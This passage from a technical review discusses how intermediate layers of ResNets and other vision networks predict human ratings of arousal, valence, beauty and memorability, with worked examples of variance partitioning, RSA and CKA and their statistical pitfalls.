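| Network | Blocks in stages 1 to 4 | End of stage 1 | End of stage 2 | End of stage 3 |
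|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| ResNet-50 | 3, 4, 6, 3 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| ResNet-101 | 3, 4, 23, 3 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.91 |
| ResNet-152 | 3, 8, 36, 3 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.94 |

At a relative depth of 0.44, ResNet-50 has just finished stage 2, whose output has 512 channels and a receptive field of 99 pixels. The block closest to that depth in ResNet-101 is the seventh of stage 3, with 1,024 channels and a receptive field of 323 pixels, which is wider than the image. If accuracy jumped at the start of stage 3 in both networks, their average profile would show two smaller jumps at different depths. With many networks, the average could appear to rise gradually even though accuracy jumps in each network.

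The value also depends on what counts as a layer. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (Uselis and Oh, 2025) divides a ResNet into 8 layers, while Schilling and colleagues measured 175 in their ResNet-50. A vision transformer's layers differ from those of a ResNet.

Some evidence does support matching layers by relative depth. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) found that the most similar layers of different ResNets tend to be at about the same relative depth, at least in networks of moderate size. But the paper's CIFAR networks divide their layers evenly between three stages, so each stage ends at the same relative depth in every network, and matching by relative depth is nearly the same as matching by stage. ImageNet ResNets don't divide their layers evenly, so comparing them at the ends of their stages is safer.

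### What one depth adds to another

Variance partitioning measures how much of the prediction two depths share. The researcher fits three probes, one to the early stage, one to the late stage and one to both together, and calculates the share of variance that each explains in held-out images. Suppose the early stage alone explains 0.20, the late stage alone 0.45, and both together 0.48. Then

$$\text{unique to early} = R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{late}} = 0.48 - 0.45 = 0.03$$

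$$\text{unique to late} = R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{early}} = 0.48 - 0.20 = 0.28$$

$$\text{shared} = R^2_{\text{early}} + R^2_{\text{late}} - R^2_{\text{both}} = 0.20 + 0.45 - 0.48 = 0.17$$

The late stage also predicts 85% of what the early stage predicts (0.17 of its 0.20 score). This overlap does not establish how the late stage got the information, which it could have received through the skip connections or computed again in another form.

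A unique contribution of 0.03 is also small enough to need testing. The standard error of an $R^2$ of 0.48 is about 0.024 with 900 images and 0.07 with 100. The difference between two scores can be estimated more precisely than either score, but a study with 100 images could easily miss a contribution of this size or find one that isn't there.

Four stages can be combined in 15 ways, and fully partitioning their contributions requires a probe for each combination. Measuring only the unique contribution of each stage takes five probes, one with all four stages and four that each leave out one stage. A joint probe alone, such as one fitted to Lu and colleagues' list of averages from every stage, can show how well the stages predict together but not what each adds.

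Unique contributions depend on which other depths are in the comparison. Two neighbouring blocks might each explain 0.450 of the variance alone and 0.455 together, which leaves each with a unique contribution of only 0.005, even though removing both could lower the explained variance a great deal. In a comparison of all sixteen blocks, nearly every unique contribution could be close to zero even if the features predict the response well. For this reason, stages are usually better units for variance partitioning than blocks.

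The shared part can be negative. In the earlier example, a channel holds texture at the end of stage 2 and the sum of texture and warmth after the first block of stage 3. If people's ratings depend only on warmth, texture alone explains none of the variance, the sum explains half, and the two together explain all of it. The unique contributions are then 0.5 for stage 2 and 1.0 for stage 3, and the shared part is −0.5. Stage 2 contributes without containing any warmth because the probe can use its texture value to subtract texture from the sum. A large unique contribution from an early stage therefore doesn't prove that the stage holds the information people used.

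Overfitting can produce negative values too. A joint probe has more features than either single-stage probe, so it can predict responses to new images less accurately than the better of the two. Using a separate regularization penalty for each stage makes this less likely.

When there are too many layers to test every combination, researchers can add them one at a time. Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, do this to find the most useful layers of large pretrained models. They start with the layer whose ridge regression fits the target best, with some preference for features that vary about equally in all directions. From every remaining layer, they then remove whatever a linear model can predict from the chosen ones:

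$$\tilde{X}_\ell = X_\ell - X_S(X_S^\top X_S + \varepsilon I)^{-1}X_S^\top X_\ell$$

Here $X_S$ contains the features of the chosen layers, $X_\ell$ those of a candidate layer, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The method tests how well the remainder $\tilde{X}_\ell$ predicts the error that is left, adds the best candidate, and repeats. The score also rewards well-separated categories and penalises candidates that closely resemble a chosen layer, so it does not measure added prediction alone.

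When applied to human responses, the method credits the first layer chosen with all the variance it shares with later ones. In the example above, starting with the late stage credits it with 0.45 and the early stage with 0.03, while starting with the early stage credits it with 0.28 and the late stage with 0.20. Batra and colleagues also refit each chosen layer to the original target and add up the predictions. If two layers each predict 80% of how far an image's rating lies from the mean, their sum predicts 160%, and the "error that is left" no longer measures what remains to be explained. A study of unique contributions should refit one joint probe on all the chosen layers after each addition.

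### How alike the features are

Features from different stages are difficult to compare directly because stages differ in their number of channels, and channel 12 of one stage has no particular relation to channel 12 of another. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoid this problem by measuring how similar the same images are to one another within each stage, then comparing those similarities across stages.

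For RSA, the researcher calculates a dissimilarity between every pair of images at each stage, such as the distance between their features or one minus their correlation. With $n$ images, this gives $n(n-1)/2$ values per stage, or 404,550 for 900 photographs. The RSA score is the correlation between the two lists,

$$\text{RSA} = \text{corr}\left(\{D^X_{ij}\}_{i<j},\; \{D^Y_{ij}\}_{i<j}\right)$$

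where $D^X_{ij}$ is the dissimilarity of images $i$ and $j$ at one stage and $D^Y_{ij}$ their dissimilarity at the other. Researchers often use a rank correlation, which needs only the order of the dissimilarities.

CKA starts from similarities instead. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the features of the two stages, with one row per image and each column centred to a mean of zero. The matrices $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$ contain the dot product of every pair of images. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, define linear CKA as

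$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is 1 if the two stages have the same similarities up to an overall scale, and 0 if no feature at one stage correlates with any feature at the other.

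Four photographs are enough to show how the two measures work. In this example, the early stage has one feature, brightness, and the late stage has two, scene and brightness.

| Photograph | Early: brightness | Late: scene | Late: brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beach by day | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Beach at dusk | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Kitchen by day | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Kitchen at dusk | −1 | −2 | −1 |

The early feature has a dot product of 0 with the scene feature and 4 with the late brightness feature, so the numerator of CKA is $0^2 + 4^2 = 16$. The denominator is $4 \times \sqrt{16^2 + 4^2} \approx 66$, so CKA is about 0.24. For RSA, the early distances are 0 for the two pairs with the same light and 2 for the other four. The late distances are 4 for the pairs with the same light, 2 for those with the same scene, and 4.47 for those that differ in both. The rank correlation between the two lists is exactly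 0.

Both scores are low, even though a linear probe could recover brightness perfectly from either stage. CKA is low because the scene feature has four times the variance of brightness and so dominates the similarities at the late stage. If the scene feature ranged from −10 to 10, CKA would fall to 0.01, but the probe would still recover brightness perfectly.

CKA and RSA give different values here because they treat the mean differently. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) explain in *Centered Kernel Distance* that RSA compares the same quantities as CKA if researchers use squared Euclidean distances and subtract the mean of each row and column from the distance matrix. Ordinary RSA skips this centring and often uses another dissimilarity, so its scores aren't comparable with CKA values.

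CKA stays the same when the features are rotated or all multiplied by the same number, but it changes when individual features are rescaled. Standardising each channel first can therefore alter the result. Kornblith and colleagues argue that a measure should be sensitive to such rescaling. They prove that a measure unaffected by every invertible linear transformation gives the same score to all sets of features that have at least as many independent dimensions as there are images. With flattened ResNet features and 900 photographs, such a measure would give every stage the same score.

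Another test of the similarity measures used ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Each layer of one network should be most similar to the layer in the same position in another. Linear CKA matched layers correctly 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and versions of canonical correlation analysis, an older method, at most 15.1%.

### What CKA shows inside ResNets

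In a 62-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, Kornblith and colleagues found that block outputs resembled other block outputs, but features inside the blocks did not. Layers were also more similar within a stage than between stages. Both results are consistent with skip connections carrying a running total through each stage. As a result, a map of CKA values for every operation in a ResNet has a checkerboard pattern that comes from the network's design rather than from the images.

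Nguyen and colleagues compared every pair of layers in ResNets of many sizes. As the networks became deeper or wider, a long run of consecutive layers, mostly in the last two stages, developed almost identical representations, as measured by CKA. They call this a block structure, although it can span many residual blocks and also appears in networks without skip connections. Smaller networks developed it when they had fewer training images, so it depends on the size of the network relative to its training data.

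Linear probes for object categories improved steadily with depth in networks without a block structure, but hardly improved within the block structure of networks that had one. When Nguyen and colleagues deleted residual blocks from the middle stage of these latter networks, accuracy barely changed. In a depth profile, accuracy at predicting a human response may therefore stay flat across some layers simply because the network does very little there.

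The cause turned out to be a single direction in the features. CKA can also be written as

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda^i_X\lambda^j_Y\langle u^i_X, u^j_Y\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda^i_X)^2}\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda^j_Y)^2}}$$

where $u^i_X$ is the $i$-th principal component of $X$, scaled to length one, and $\lambda^i_X$ is the variance it explains. If the first component explains nearly all the variance at both depths, CKA only measures how well these two components match. Inside the block structure, one component explained most of the variance and passed almost unchanged from layer to layer. When the researchers removed it, the block structure nearly disappeared.

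*On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) later traced this component to a small group of images. These had blue backgrounds in one 164-layer ResNet and white backgrounds in another with the same design but a different random initialization. Their values on the first component were orders of magnitude larger than the median. Leaving out the most extreme 10% of images removed the block structure in all three networks tested, and leaving out 1% was enough in one of them. Training with random colour changes also reduced the block structure.

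A standard ResNet-50 is trained on far more images than these networks were, so it seems less likely to have a strong block structure. Researchers can check by calculating how much variance the first principal component explains at each stage and testing whether a few images account for that variance.

### When CKA misleads

The effect of dominant images is part of a more general sensitivity to outliers. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, derived what happens when a copy of the features differs from the original only in the position of some images. If a single image moves further and further away, CKA between the original and the copy approaches

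$$\frac{1}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\lVert x\rVert^2}{\text{mean of }\lVert x_i\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

where $x$ is the image's original feature list and $\gamma$ estimates how many dimensions the features effectively use. For 900 photographs, an image of typical size and 25 effective dimensions, the limit is 5/899, or about 0.006. The other 899 photographs have not moved at all.

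Davari and colleagues also shifted a group of CIFAR-10 images in a direction that kept the categories separable. CKA dropped quickly towards 0, although one linear classifier could still sort both versions with more than 90% accuracy. In another experiment, they retrained wide versions of ResNet-34 to match the CKA map of a narrow one. The maps became nearly identical to the target, while accuracy changed only slightly (93.9% to 93.3%, 93.7% to 94.1%, and 93.7% to 93.2%). Networks may not change like this during ordinary training, since these manipulations were deliberate. But they show that CKA can differ greatly when what a linear probe can read is almost the same.

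Two stages can also have a CKA close to 1 and still predict a human response very differently if the response depends on low-variance components. Davari and colleagues cite work in which removing such components hardly changed CKA but made probes significantly less accurate.

A different problem arises when there are fewer images than features. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, show that ordinary CKA then gives high scores even to unrelated random numbers. For $N$ images and random features with $P_1$ and $P_2$ columns, the expected score is approximately

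$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\left(1 + \frac{N+1}{P_1}\right)\left(1 + \frac{N+1}{P_2}\right)}}$$

With 900 images and as many features as the flattened outputs of stages 1 and 4 of ResNet-50, random numbers would get a similarity score of 0.995. Averaging the features over positions lowers this bias but makes it depend on depth. Random features would score 0.28 with as many channels as stages 1 and 2, and 0.61 with as many as stages 3 and 4, so later stages could seem more alike just because they have more channels. Real features are correlated with each other and behave like a smaller number of random ones, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

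Murphy and colleagues found the same problem when they compared ResNet-18 with brain recordings. Ordinary CKA rose from layer to layer, even after they shuffled which recording went with which image. Such a rise is evidence only of the sizes of the layers and the general structure of the data.

The bias comes from comparing each image with itself. These values lie on the diagonals of $K$ and $L$ and are always positive, and with many features they outweigh the rest. The usual correction sets both diagonals to zero, which gives matrices $\tilde{K}$ and $\tilde{L}$, and replaces the sum $\sum K_{ij}L_{ij}$ with

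$$\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\text{tr}(\tilde{K}\tilde{L}) + \frac{(\mathbf{1}^\top\tilde{K}\mathbf{1})(\mathbf{1}^\top\tilde{L}\mathbf{1})}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2}\mathbf{1}^\top\tilde{K}\tilde{L}\mathbf{1}\right]$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The two sums in the denominator of CKA change in the same way. With this debiased version, Murphy and colleagues got scores of about zero for random and shuffled data. Nguyen and colleagues used the same correction to calculate CKA from batches of 256 images, which saves memory.

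Debiased CKA can still be too low when researchers have only a sample of the features, as in recordings from a few hundred neurons. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, found that it then shrinks by a factor of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{Q_a}{Q_a + \gamma_a - 1}}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{Q_b}{Q_b + \gamma_b - 1}}$$

where $Q_a$ and $Q_b$ are the numbers of sampled features and $\gamma_a$ and $\gamma_b$ the effective dimensions of the full sets. With 200 features from each of two perfectly matched systems of 300 dimensions, CKA would be 0.40 instead of 1. Their estimator corrects for this by also leaving out comparisons of a feature with itself. Two stages of a ResNet don't have this problem if the researcher uses all their features, but a random subset of features brings it back.

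Xiong and colleagues prove that CKA has no unbiased estimator. They propose instead using a distance between the two centred similarity matrices. The square of this distance does have an unbiased estimator, whose variance shrinks as the numbers of images and features grow, at a rate that doesn't depend on how complex the images are. However, the distance isn't normalised, so doubling every feature value at one stage changes it, and researchers have to put the stages on a common scale before comparing them. Xiong and colleagues do not claim that the distance is better than CKA in general. *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (2025) instead modifies CKA to follow the curved, lower-dimensional surface on which the images' features are assumed to lie.

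More images help with most of these problems, and they are easy to get because comparing two stages requires no human responses. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA between models was stable with samples of 10,000 images. A version of CKA that focuses on close neighbours still varied slightly more with 30,000. Researchers with 900 rated photographs could compare stages on thousands of unrated ones if they show similar things.

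### Intermediate layers on new tasks and images

A network's last layers are best for identifying the categories it was trained on, but earlier layers can be better for other tasks or unfamiliar images. The clearest evidence from ResNets comes from Uselis and Oh, who trained linear probes at several depths of frozen networks and tested them on images that differed from the networks' training images. The table shows how many percentage points better the best intermediate layer did than the last layer when the probes could also learn from the changed images.

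| Test images | ResNets | Vision transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Digits whose colours have a new relation to the labels | +16.8 | +1.1 |
| CIFAR-10 with added noise and other damage | +6.3 | +1.3 |
| CIFAR-100 with added noise and other damage | +1.6 | −0.2 |
| Celebrity faces, accuracy for the worst-served group | +6.3 | not reported |

The advantage of intermediate layers was larger for ResNets on all three datasets with results for both designs. It remained when Uselis and Oh used nonlinear probes and when they controlled for the number of features. Choosing the best of several layers slightly favors the intermediate ones, which might account for a difference of 1.6 points but hardly for one of 16.8.

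The other recent results in machine vision come from transformers. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) tested a transformer with 86 million parameters on a range of datasets and found that the last layers did worse the more the images differed from the training data. Skean and colleagues had earlier found that most vision transformers improve right up to the last layers, which the 2026 paper attributes to their use of familiar kinds of images. Odonnat and colleagues report the same pattern for a transformer of this size. After they continued training it on the new images, accuracy rose all the way to the last layer. An early peak can therefore result from a mismatch between the network's training and the new images, rather than from its architecture.

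Counting how often an intermediate layer beats the last one can mislead, because a network has several intermediate layers and only one last layer. *Unlocking Chemical Insights* (Pinto, 2025) tested five networks that process molecules, none of them an image ResNet, on 22 prediction tasks. An intermediate layer beat the last one in 81% of cases, by 5.4% on average. But the networks have 12, 15, 5, 5 and 4 layers, so if all the layers in each network were equally good and chance decided which scored highest, it would still be an intermediate layer 84% of the time. The size of the gains is better evidence than their frequency, but even the size is inflated if researchers choose the best layer by its test score.

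Predicting human ratings is a new task for a network trained to recognise objects, and paintings or abstract patterns are also unfamiliar images. A drop in probe accuracy at stage 4 could reflect this mismatch and have little to do with how people respond. Researchers can test this by fitting probes for object categories, or another labelled property, to the same images. If those probes are also most accurate at stage 3, the drop isn't specific to predicting human responses.

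## Ratings of feeling, beauty and memorability

In the largest survey of people's ratings, the best probes for predicting them were close to the end of a network. Uselis and Oh's results on new tasks might lead one to expect them somewhere in the middle.

### Arousal, valence and beauty in 180 networks

Conwell and colleagues probed every layer of 180 vision networks, including 72 trained on ImageNet photographs to recognise objects. They predicted three mean ratings for each of the 900 OASIS photographs: arousal (how strong a feeling the picture evokes), valence (how pleasant that feeling is) and beauty. A second collection, the Vessel set, has more than 500 images of art, faces, landscapes, and building interiors and exteriors, rated only for beauty.

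The table gives averages over the 72 object-recognition networks, using each network's best layer for accuracy.

| Rating | Images | Correlation with mean rating | Share of explainable variance | Relative depth of best layer | Slope of accuracy over depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arousal | OASIS | 0.688 | 0.511 | 0.934 | 0.523 |
| Valence | OASIS | 0.663 | 0.450 | 0.955 | 0.438 |
| Beauty | OASIS | 0.746 | 0.570 | 0.956 | 0.471 |
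| Beauty | Vessel | 0.671 | 0.607 | 0.887 | 0.263 |

The last column gives the slopes of straight lines fitted to accuracy against relative depth, so a slope of 0.471 means the line rises by 0.471 from the start of the network to its end. Conwell and colleagues report an average rise of 0.424 from first to last layer. This is also the mean of the four slopes, so it probably describes the fitted lines rather than the measured difference between the first and last layers. A straight line could hide a plateau or a dip, but accuracy rose at almost every step when the researchers grouped layers by depth.

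The survey includes ResNets, but these averages pool them with other designs. If each convolution, normalisation, addition and ReLU in a ResNet-50 counts as a layer, stage 4 covers relative depths from about 0.80 to 0.99, which includes all four averages. The average for beauty in OASIS would fall in the stage's third block and the average for the Vessel set in its second. Probing only the end of each stage could not detect this difference.

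The two rows for beauty used the same networks and the same kind of readout, so the earlier peak and flatter slope in the Vessel set must come from the images, the raters or the wording of the question. I suspect the images, because faces, landscapes and interiors look so different that early features may be enough to tell them apart. If their average ratings also differ, a probe can predict some of the variation in ratings from these categories alone.

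For arousal, the average network's predictions matched the group's mean ratings better than 78% of individual raters did. The figure was 74% for beauty in OASIS and 100% for the Vessel set, but only 17% for valence.

The networks were much worse at predicting individuals' ratings. When Conwell and colleagues refitted the best layers to each rater, the correlations for beauty averaged 0.43 and ranged from −0.08 to 0.67. People whose taste resembled the group's were easier to predict (a correlation of 0.68). Because the researchers reused layers they had already chosen, these results don't show whether the best depth varies from person to person.

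### What the networks had learned

The 72 object-recognition networks predicted the ratings much better than their untrained copies. Hedges' g, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation, averaged 7.43, and 0.8 usually counts as large. The networks' layout and number of features therefore can't explain the accuracy of the best layers. But the comparison covers only the best layers, so an untrained network's accuracy could still rise with depth while staying lower overall.

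The most direct evidence about ResNets comes from the 24 Taskonomy encoders, which share the ResNet-50 design and were trained on the same indoor photographs but for different tasks. The encoders for recognising objects and scenes ranked in the top two for all four sets of ratings. When Conwell and colleagues resampled the raters 1,000 times, one of these two encoders came first every time. Second place was less certain for beauty in the Vessel set, where an encoder for another task came second in 272 samples. Because only the tasks differed, the ranking must come from them. The ranking provides little evidence about depth because it used only each encoder's best layer.

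Networks do not appear to need category labels to predict feelings. Self-supervised networks learn from images without labels, for instance by giving similar features to two altered versions of one photograph. The 22 self-supervised networks trained on ImageNet had a mean accuracy of 0.688, against 0.685 for those trained on labels, and the difference was not significant.

These two findings are compatible. As Conwell and colleagues point out, self-supervised networks may learn features that separate categories even without labels. Features that distinguish a beach from a rubbish tip would help predict ratings however the network learned them.

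### Art, faces and landscapes

Accuracy depended heavily on what the pictures showed. In OASIS, the average correlation was 0.756 for scenes and 0.608 for people. In the Vessel set, it was 0.884 for faces and 0.451 for art.

The figure for art is low partly because raters agreed less about art than about landscapes. When Conwell and colleagues correlated each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's, the mean was 0.575 for landscapes in the Vessel set and 0.275 for art. When people disagree this much, their average rating is noisy and no model can predict it well. After correction for noise, the best ImageNet network for art explained 0.617 of the explainable variance, with a 95% interval from 0.253 to 0.977. That interval is too wide to show whether object-recognition features are poorly suited to art or whether there is just less shared taste to predict.

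Probes also transferred poorly between kinds of picture. Probes fitted to landscapes in one set predicted the beauty of landscapes in the other with correlations of about 0.45 and 0.47, depending on which set was used for fitting. A probe fitted to the Vessel faces and tested on OASIS reached only 0.055. So the late layers don't seem to contain one direction for beauty that works for every picture. Each probe uses a combination of features that suits the pictures it was fitted to, and a depth profile for faces need not resemble one for landscapes.

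### Training with captions

The survey's best predictor was a vision transformer from CLIP, which trains an image network and a text network together so that a picture and its caption get similar features. It explained 87.0% of the explainable variance, averaged over the four sets of ratings, compared with 72.9% for the best network trained on images without captions. For art, the figures were 92.4% and 61.7%, but the estimates were so noisy that their intervals overlap.

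CLIP had also been trained on far more images than its closest rival, 400 million with captions against 14 million. Conwell and colleagues therefore tested nine transformers trained on the same 15 million captioned images. The networks came in three sizes, and each size was trained in three ways: on images alone, on matching images to captions, and on both tasks.

Training with captions instead of images alone did not reliably improve predictions. The share of explainable variance rose by 0.041 in the small network and 0.046 in the large one, but fell by 0.009 in the middle one. Training on both tasks gave the best result at every size. The original large CLIP still beat the large network trained on both by another 0.121, so much of its lead probably comes from its training images. Captions can also include the judgments being predicted. For example, a network that learns to match a sunset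 to the words "a beautiful sunset" has received something close to a beauty rating.

In the companion paper *Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics*, Conwell, Hamblin and colleagues (2024) predicted the OASIS beauty ratings from each layer of the same nine transformers. Accuracy was generally higher in deeper layers under all three kinds of training, with or without captions, and the final layer was often the best. Adding captions to image-only training raised the explained share by 0.067, but replacing image-only training with caption training made no significant difference. They did not test these effects in ResNets.

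The researchers also tested how much predictive power remained when captions replaced the images. They had software write a caption for each photograph, passed the caption through the language model GPT-2, and fitted probes to GPT-2's layers. The GPT-2 probes explained 38.6% of the explainable variance in beauty ratings, compared with about 85% for the image features the software had used to write the captions. Simple word counts from the same captions explained 19.4%. The best of nine pairings of captioning software and language model reached 59.9%. Short automatic captions leave out much that a person could put into words, so 59.9% is better read as a lower bound on what language can explain.

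### Evidence for earlier features

Other work on aesthetics gives simple visual features a larger role. Caltech describes a study in which Kiyohito Iigaya and colleagues predicted which artworks people like by combining low-level features, such as hue, with high-level ones, such as how concrete a painting seems. A model trained on people's preferences for art could also predict which photographs volunteers would like. The team then used a deep network without giving it any of these features. Hue and saturation were easier to find in the network's lower layers, and concreteness and a sense of movement were easier to find in its upper layers.

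A later brain-imaging study, *Neural mechanisms underlying the hierarchical construction of perceived aesthetic value* (Iigaya, Yi and colleagues, 2023), proposes that the brain also computes aesthetic value as a weighted sum of low- and high-level features.

These results needn't conflict with a late peak, because a late layer may be the best place to read hue and content together. Iigaya's team asked which features matter, not which ResNet stage best predicts liking.

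*Predicting beauty, liking, and aesthetic quality* (Bartho, Thoemmes and Redies, 2023) is a more direct challenge. The researchers took 500 images from each of twelve collections, which came with fourteen sets of ratings. They predicted the ratings first from 20 simple image statistics, such as contrast, symmetry and average colour, and then from the convolutional layers of VGG19, a network without residual connections. They reduced each layer to its first 20 principal components. The table shows the variance explained (adjusted $R^2$).

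| Predictors | Mean of 14 ratings | Beauty in OASIS |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 layer 1 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| VGG19 layer 5 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| VGG19 layer 9 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| VGG19 layer 13 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| VGG19 layer 14 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| VGG19 layer 16 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 20 image statistics | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Statistics and layer 13 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

On average, the statistics did about as well as the best layer. The unrounded figures are 12.14% for the statistics, 11.14% for layer 13 and 17.07% for both together. The two therefore share about 6.2 percentage points, while the statistics add 5.9 and the layer adds 4.9. Some of the joint model's gain may be an artefact, because Bartho and colleagues chose the best predictors from 40 candidates for that model but from only 20 for each separate model.

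The statistics add some information that the network never received. Image size and aspect ratio were among the most consistent predictors of ratings, but the researchers had resized every picture to the same square before feeding it to VGG19, so even an early layer could not have supplied this information.

Conwell and colleagues predicted the same beauty ratings as those in the OASIS column. Their average correlation of 0.746 amounts to 56% of the variance, more than three times as much as the best VGG19 layer explains here. The photographs and ratings cannot account for a gap that large. The networks differ, but the readouts differ more. Bartho and colleagues fitted at most 20 features to 250 images at a time, while Conwell and colleagues fitted up to 5,830 features to 899 images. It would be fairer to say that 20 image statistics match 20 principal components than that they match a network.

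The steep fall after layer 14 may have occurred because a linear regression on only 20 components could not turn the pictures' content into a rating. In two of the collections, a nonlinear classifier could still identify what the pictures showed from the same components, and it did so best at layer 16. VGG19 also has three layers after the sixteenth, which the researchers did not probe.

The results also varied by image set. For ArtPics, which contains objects on white backgrounds redrawn in the style of paintings, layer 13 explained 23% of the variance and the statistics explained 9%. For AVA, which contains photographs from online contests, the statistics explained 14% and the best layer explained 4%. Raters scored AVA pictures partly on how well they fit a contest's theme, so "aesthetic quality" in AVA means something different from beauty in OASIS.

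In *Visual features explain dynamic aesthetic experiences across distinct movie content*, models built from low- and mid-level image features predicted moment-to-moment beauty ratings of two films. The models generalised from one viewer to another and from one film to the other, though less well between viewers for *Loving Vincent*, the more artistic of the two. These features are therefore enough for some prediction, but features from later stages could do better.

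### Liking and the amount of activity

A different approach keeps only how active each layer is. Tang, Cunningham and Walther (2025), in *Less is more*, suspected that people like images that take little energy to process. They used 4,914 photographs of objects and scenes, which 1,118 people had rated for enjoyment. For each photograph, they added up the activity in every layer of VGG19 after its ReLU, and then predicted the rating from these totals:

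$$\hat{y} = b + \sum_k w_k a_k, \qquad a_k = \sum_j h_{k,j}$$

Here $h_{k,j}$ is the value of unit $j$ in layer $k$, and adding up these values gives one number per layer for each image. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.397 with the ratings. A version that counted active units instead of adding up their values had a correlation of 0.372 and explained 13.3% of the variance. When Tang and colleagues added the layers one by one from early to late, almost every layer improved the fit.

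They repeated the analysis on a ResNet-50, one of the few results here for a residual network. The totals explained 9.5% of the variance, with a rank correlation of 0.313. Untrained ResNet-50s gave correlations from 0.174 to 0.309, with a mean of 0.255. The trained network was only slightly above the highest of these, so most of its correlation seems not to depend on training. The gap was wider for VGG19, where the trained network reached 0.397 and untrained ones at most 0.317.

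The finding that nearly every layer contributes differs from Conwell and colleagues' late peak because it is based on each layer's total activation, whereas theirs comes from probes of the full features. A total discards which units are active, so a late layer's total can't distinguish a strong response to a beach from an equally strong response to a car park, but a probe can. Early layers may therefore add to a sum of totals and still add nothing to a probe that has all the features of stage 4. A unique-contribution analysis with the full features from each stage of a ResNet would be the way to settle the disagreement.

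### Memorability and the strength of the response

Memorability is how likely people are to recognise a picture they have seen before. In the usual experiment, people watch a long stream of images and press a key when one repeats. The scores are fairly consistent between groups of people, with a rank correlation of 0.68 in LaMem, a collection of about 60,000 images.

Jaegle, Mehrpour and colleagues (2019), in *Population response magnitude variation in inferotemporal cortex predicts image memorability*, began with recordings from two monkeys. Inferotemporal cortex is a late visual area that is important for recognising objects. Across 107 images, the overall strength of the response in 707 recorded units correlated at 0.68 with memorability scores predicted by a network trained on human data. To find out whether this could arise from learning to see rather than learning to remember, the researchers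 measured the same thing in object-recognition networks. For each layer they calculated

$$\lVert h_k \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_j h_{k,j}^2}$$

and correlated it with the memorability of 10,000 LaMem images. Their main network, HybridCNN, has the layout of AlexNet and had learned 1,183 categories of objects and scenes. The correlation was higher than in an untrained copy at every layer, and it generally grew stronger towards the end. AlexNet and VGG-16 showed a similar rise. All three are plain networks, so this is not yet a result about ResNets.

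The same measurement would be harder to interpret in a ResNet. Within a stage, each block adds to the running total from earlier blocks, so an image with a strong response early in the stage will tend to have one at the end too. Differences between stages would be more informative than differences between neighbouring blocks.

Jaegle and colleagues note that representational similarity analysis usually starts by scaling every image's response to the same magnitude. Comparing depths this way could therefore entirely miss the strength of the response, which correlates with memorability.

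Network activity relates to liking and memorability in opposite directions. Tang and colleagues found that pictures that activated more units in VGG19 were slightly less enjoyable (rank correlation −0.16), whereas Jaegle and colleagues found that pictures that produced stronger responses were remembered better. The images and exact measures differed, but opposite signs are plausible because how much people like a picture is only weakly related to how well they remember it.

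### Early, middle and late layers in object memory

Results for memory of isolated objects were less orderly. In *The visual and semantic features that predict object memory*, Hovhannisyan, Clarke and colleagues (2021) showed people pictures of objects without backgrounds, taken from a set of 995. The next day, 263 people judged whether pictures were old or new, and another 193 did the same with the objects' names. The researchers computed the entropy of each object's activation values in layers 3, 6 and 8 of AlexNet, a plain eight-layer network, and used each layer's entropy as a measure of how distinct the object was.

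The table gives the regression coefficients for hits ("old" responses to old objects) and false alarms ("old" responses to new ones). The same regressions included simple image statistics and measures of each object's meaning.

| Test | Response | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | Hits | 0.29 | −0.45 | 0.50 |
| Pictures | False alarms | 0.28 | −0.64 | 0.35 |
| Names | Hits | 0.23 | −0.45 | 0.02 (not significant) |
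| Names | False alarms | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.51 | 0.10 (not significant) |

For each layer, hits and false alarms on the picture test change in the same direction. People are more likely to call an object with a high value at layer 3 "old" whether or not they have seen it, so the object seems more familiar without being better remembered. I therefore doubt that the table shows distinctiveness helping memory at some depths and harming it at others, even though the middle layer has the opposite sign to the other two.

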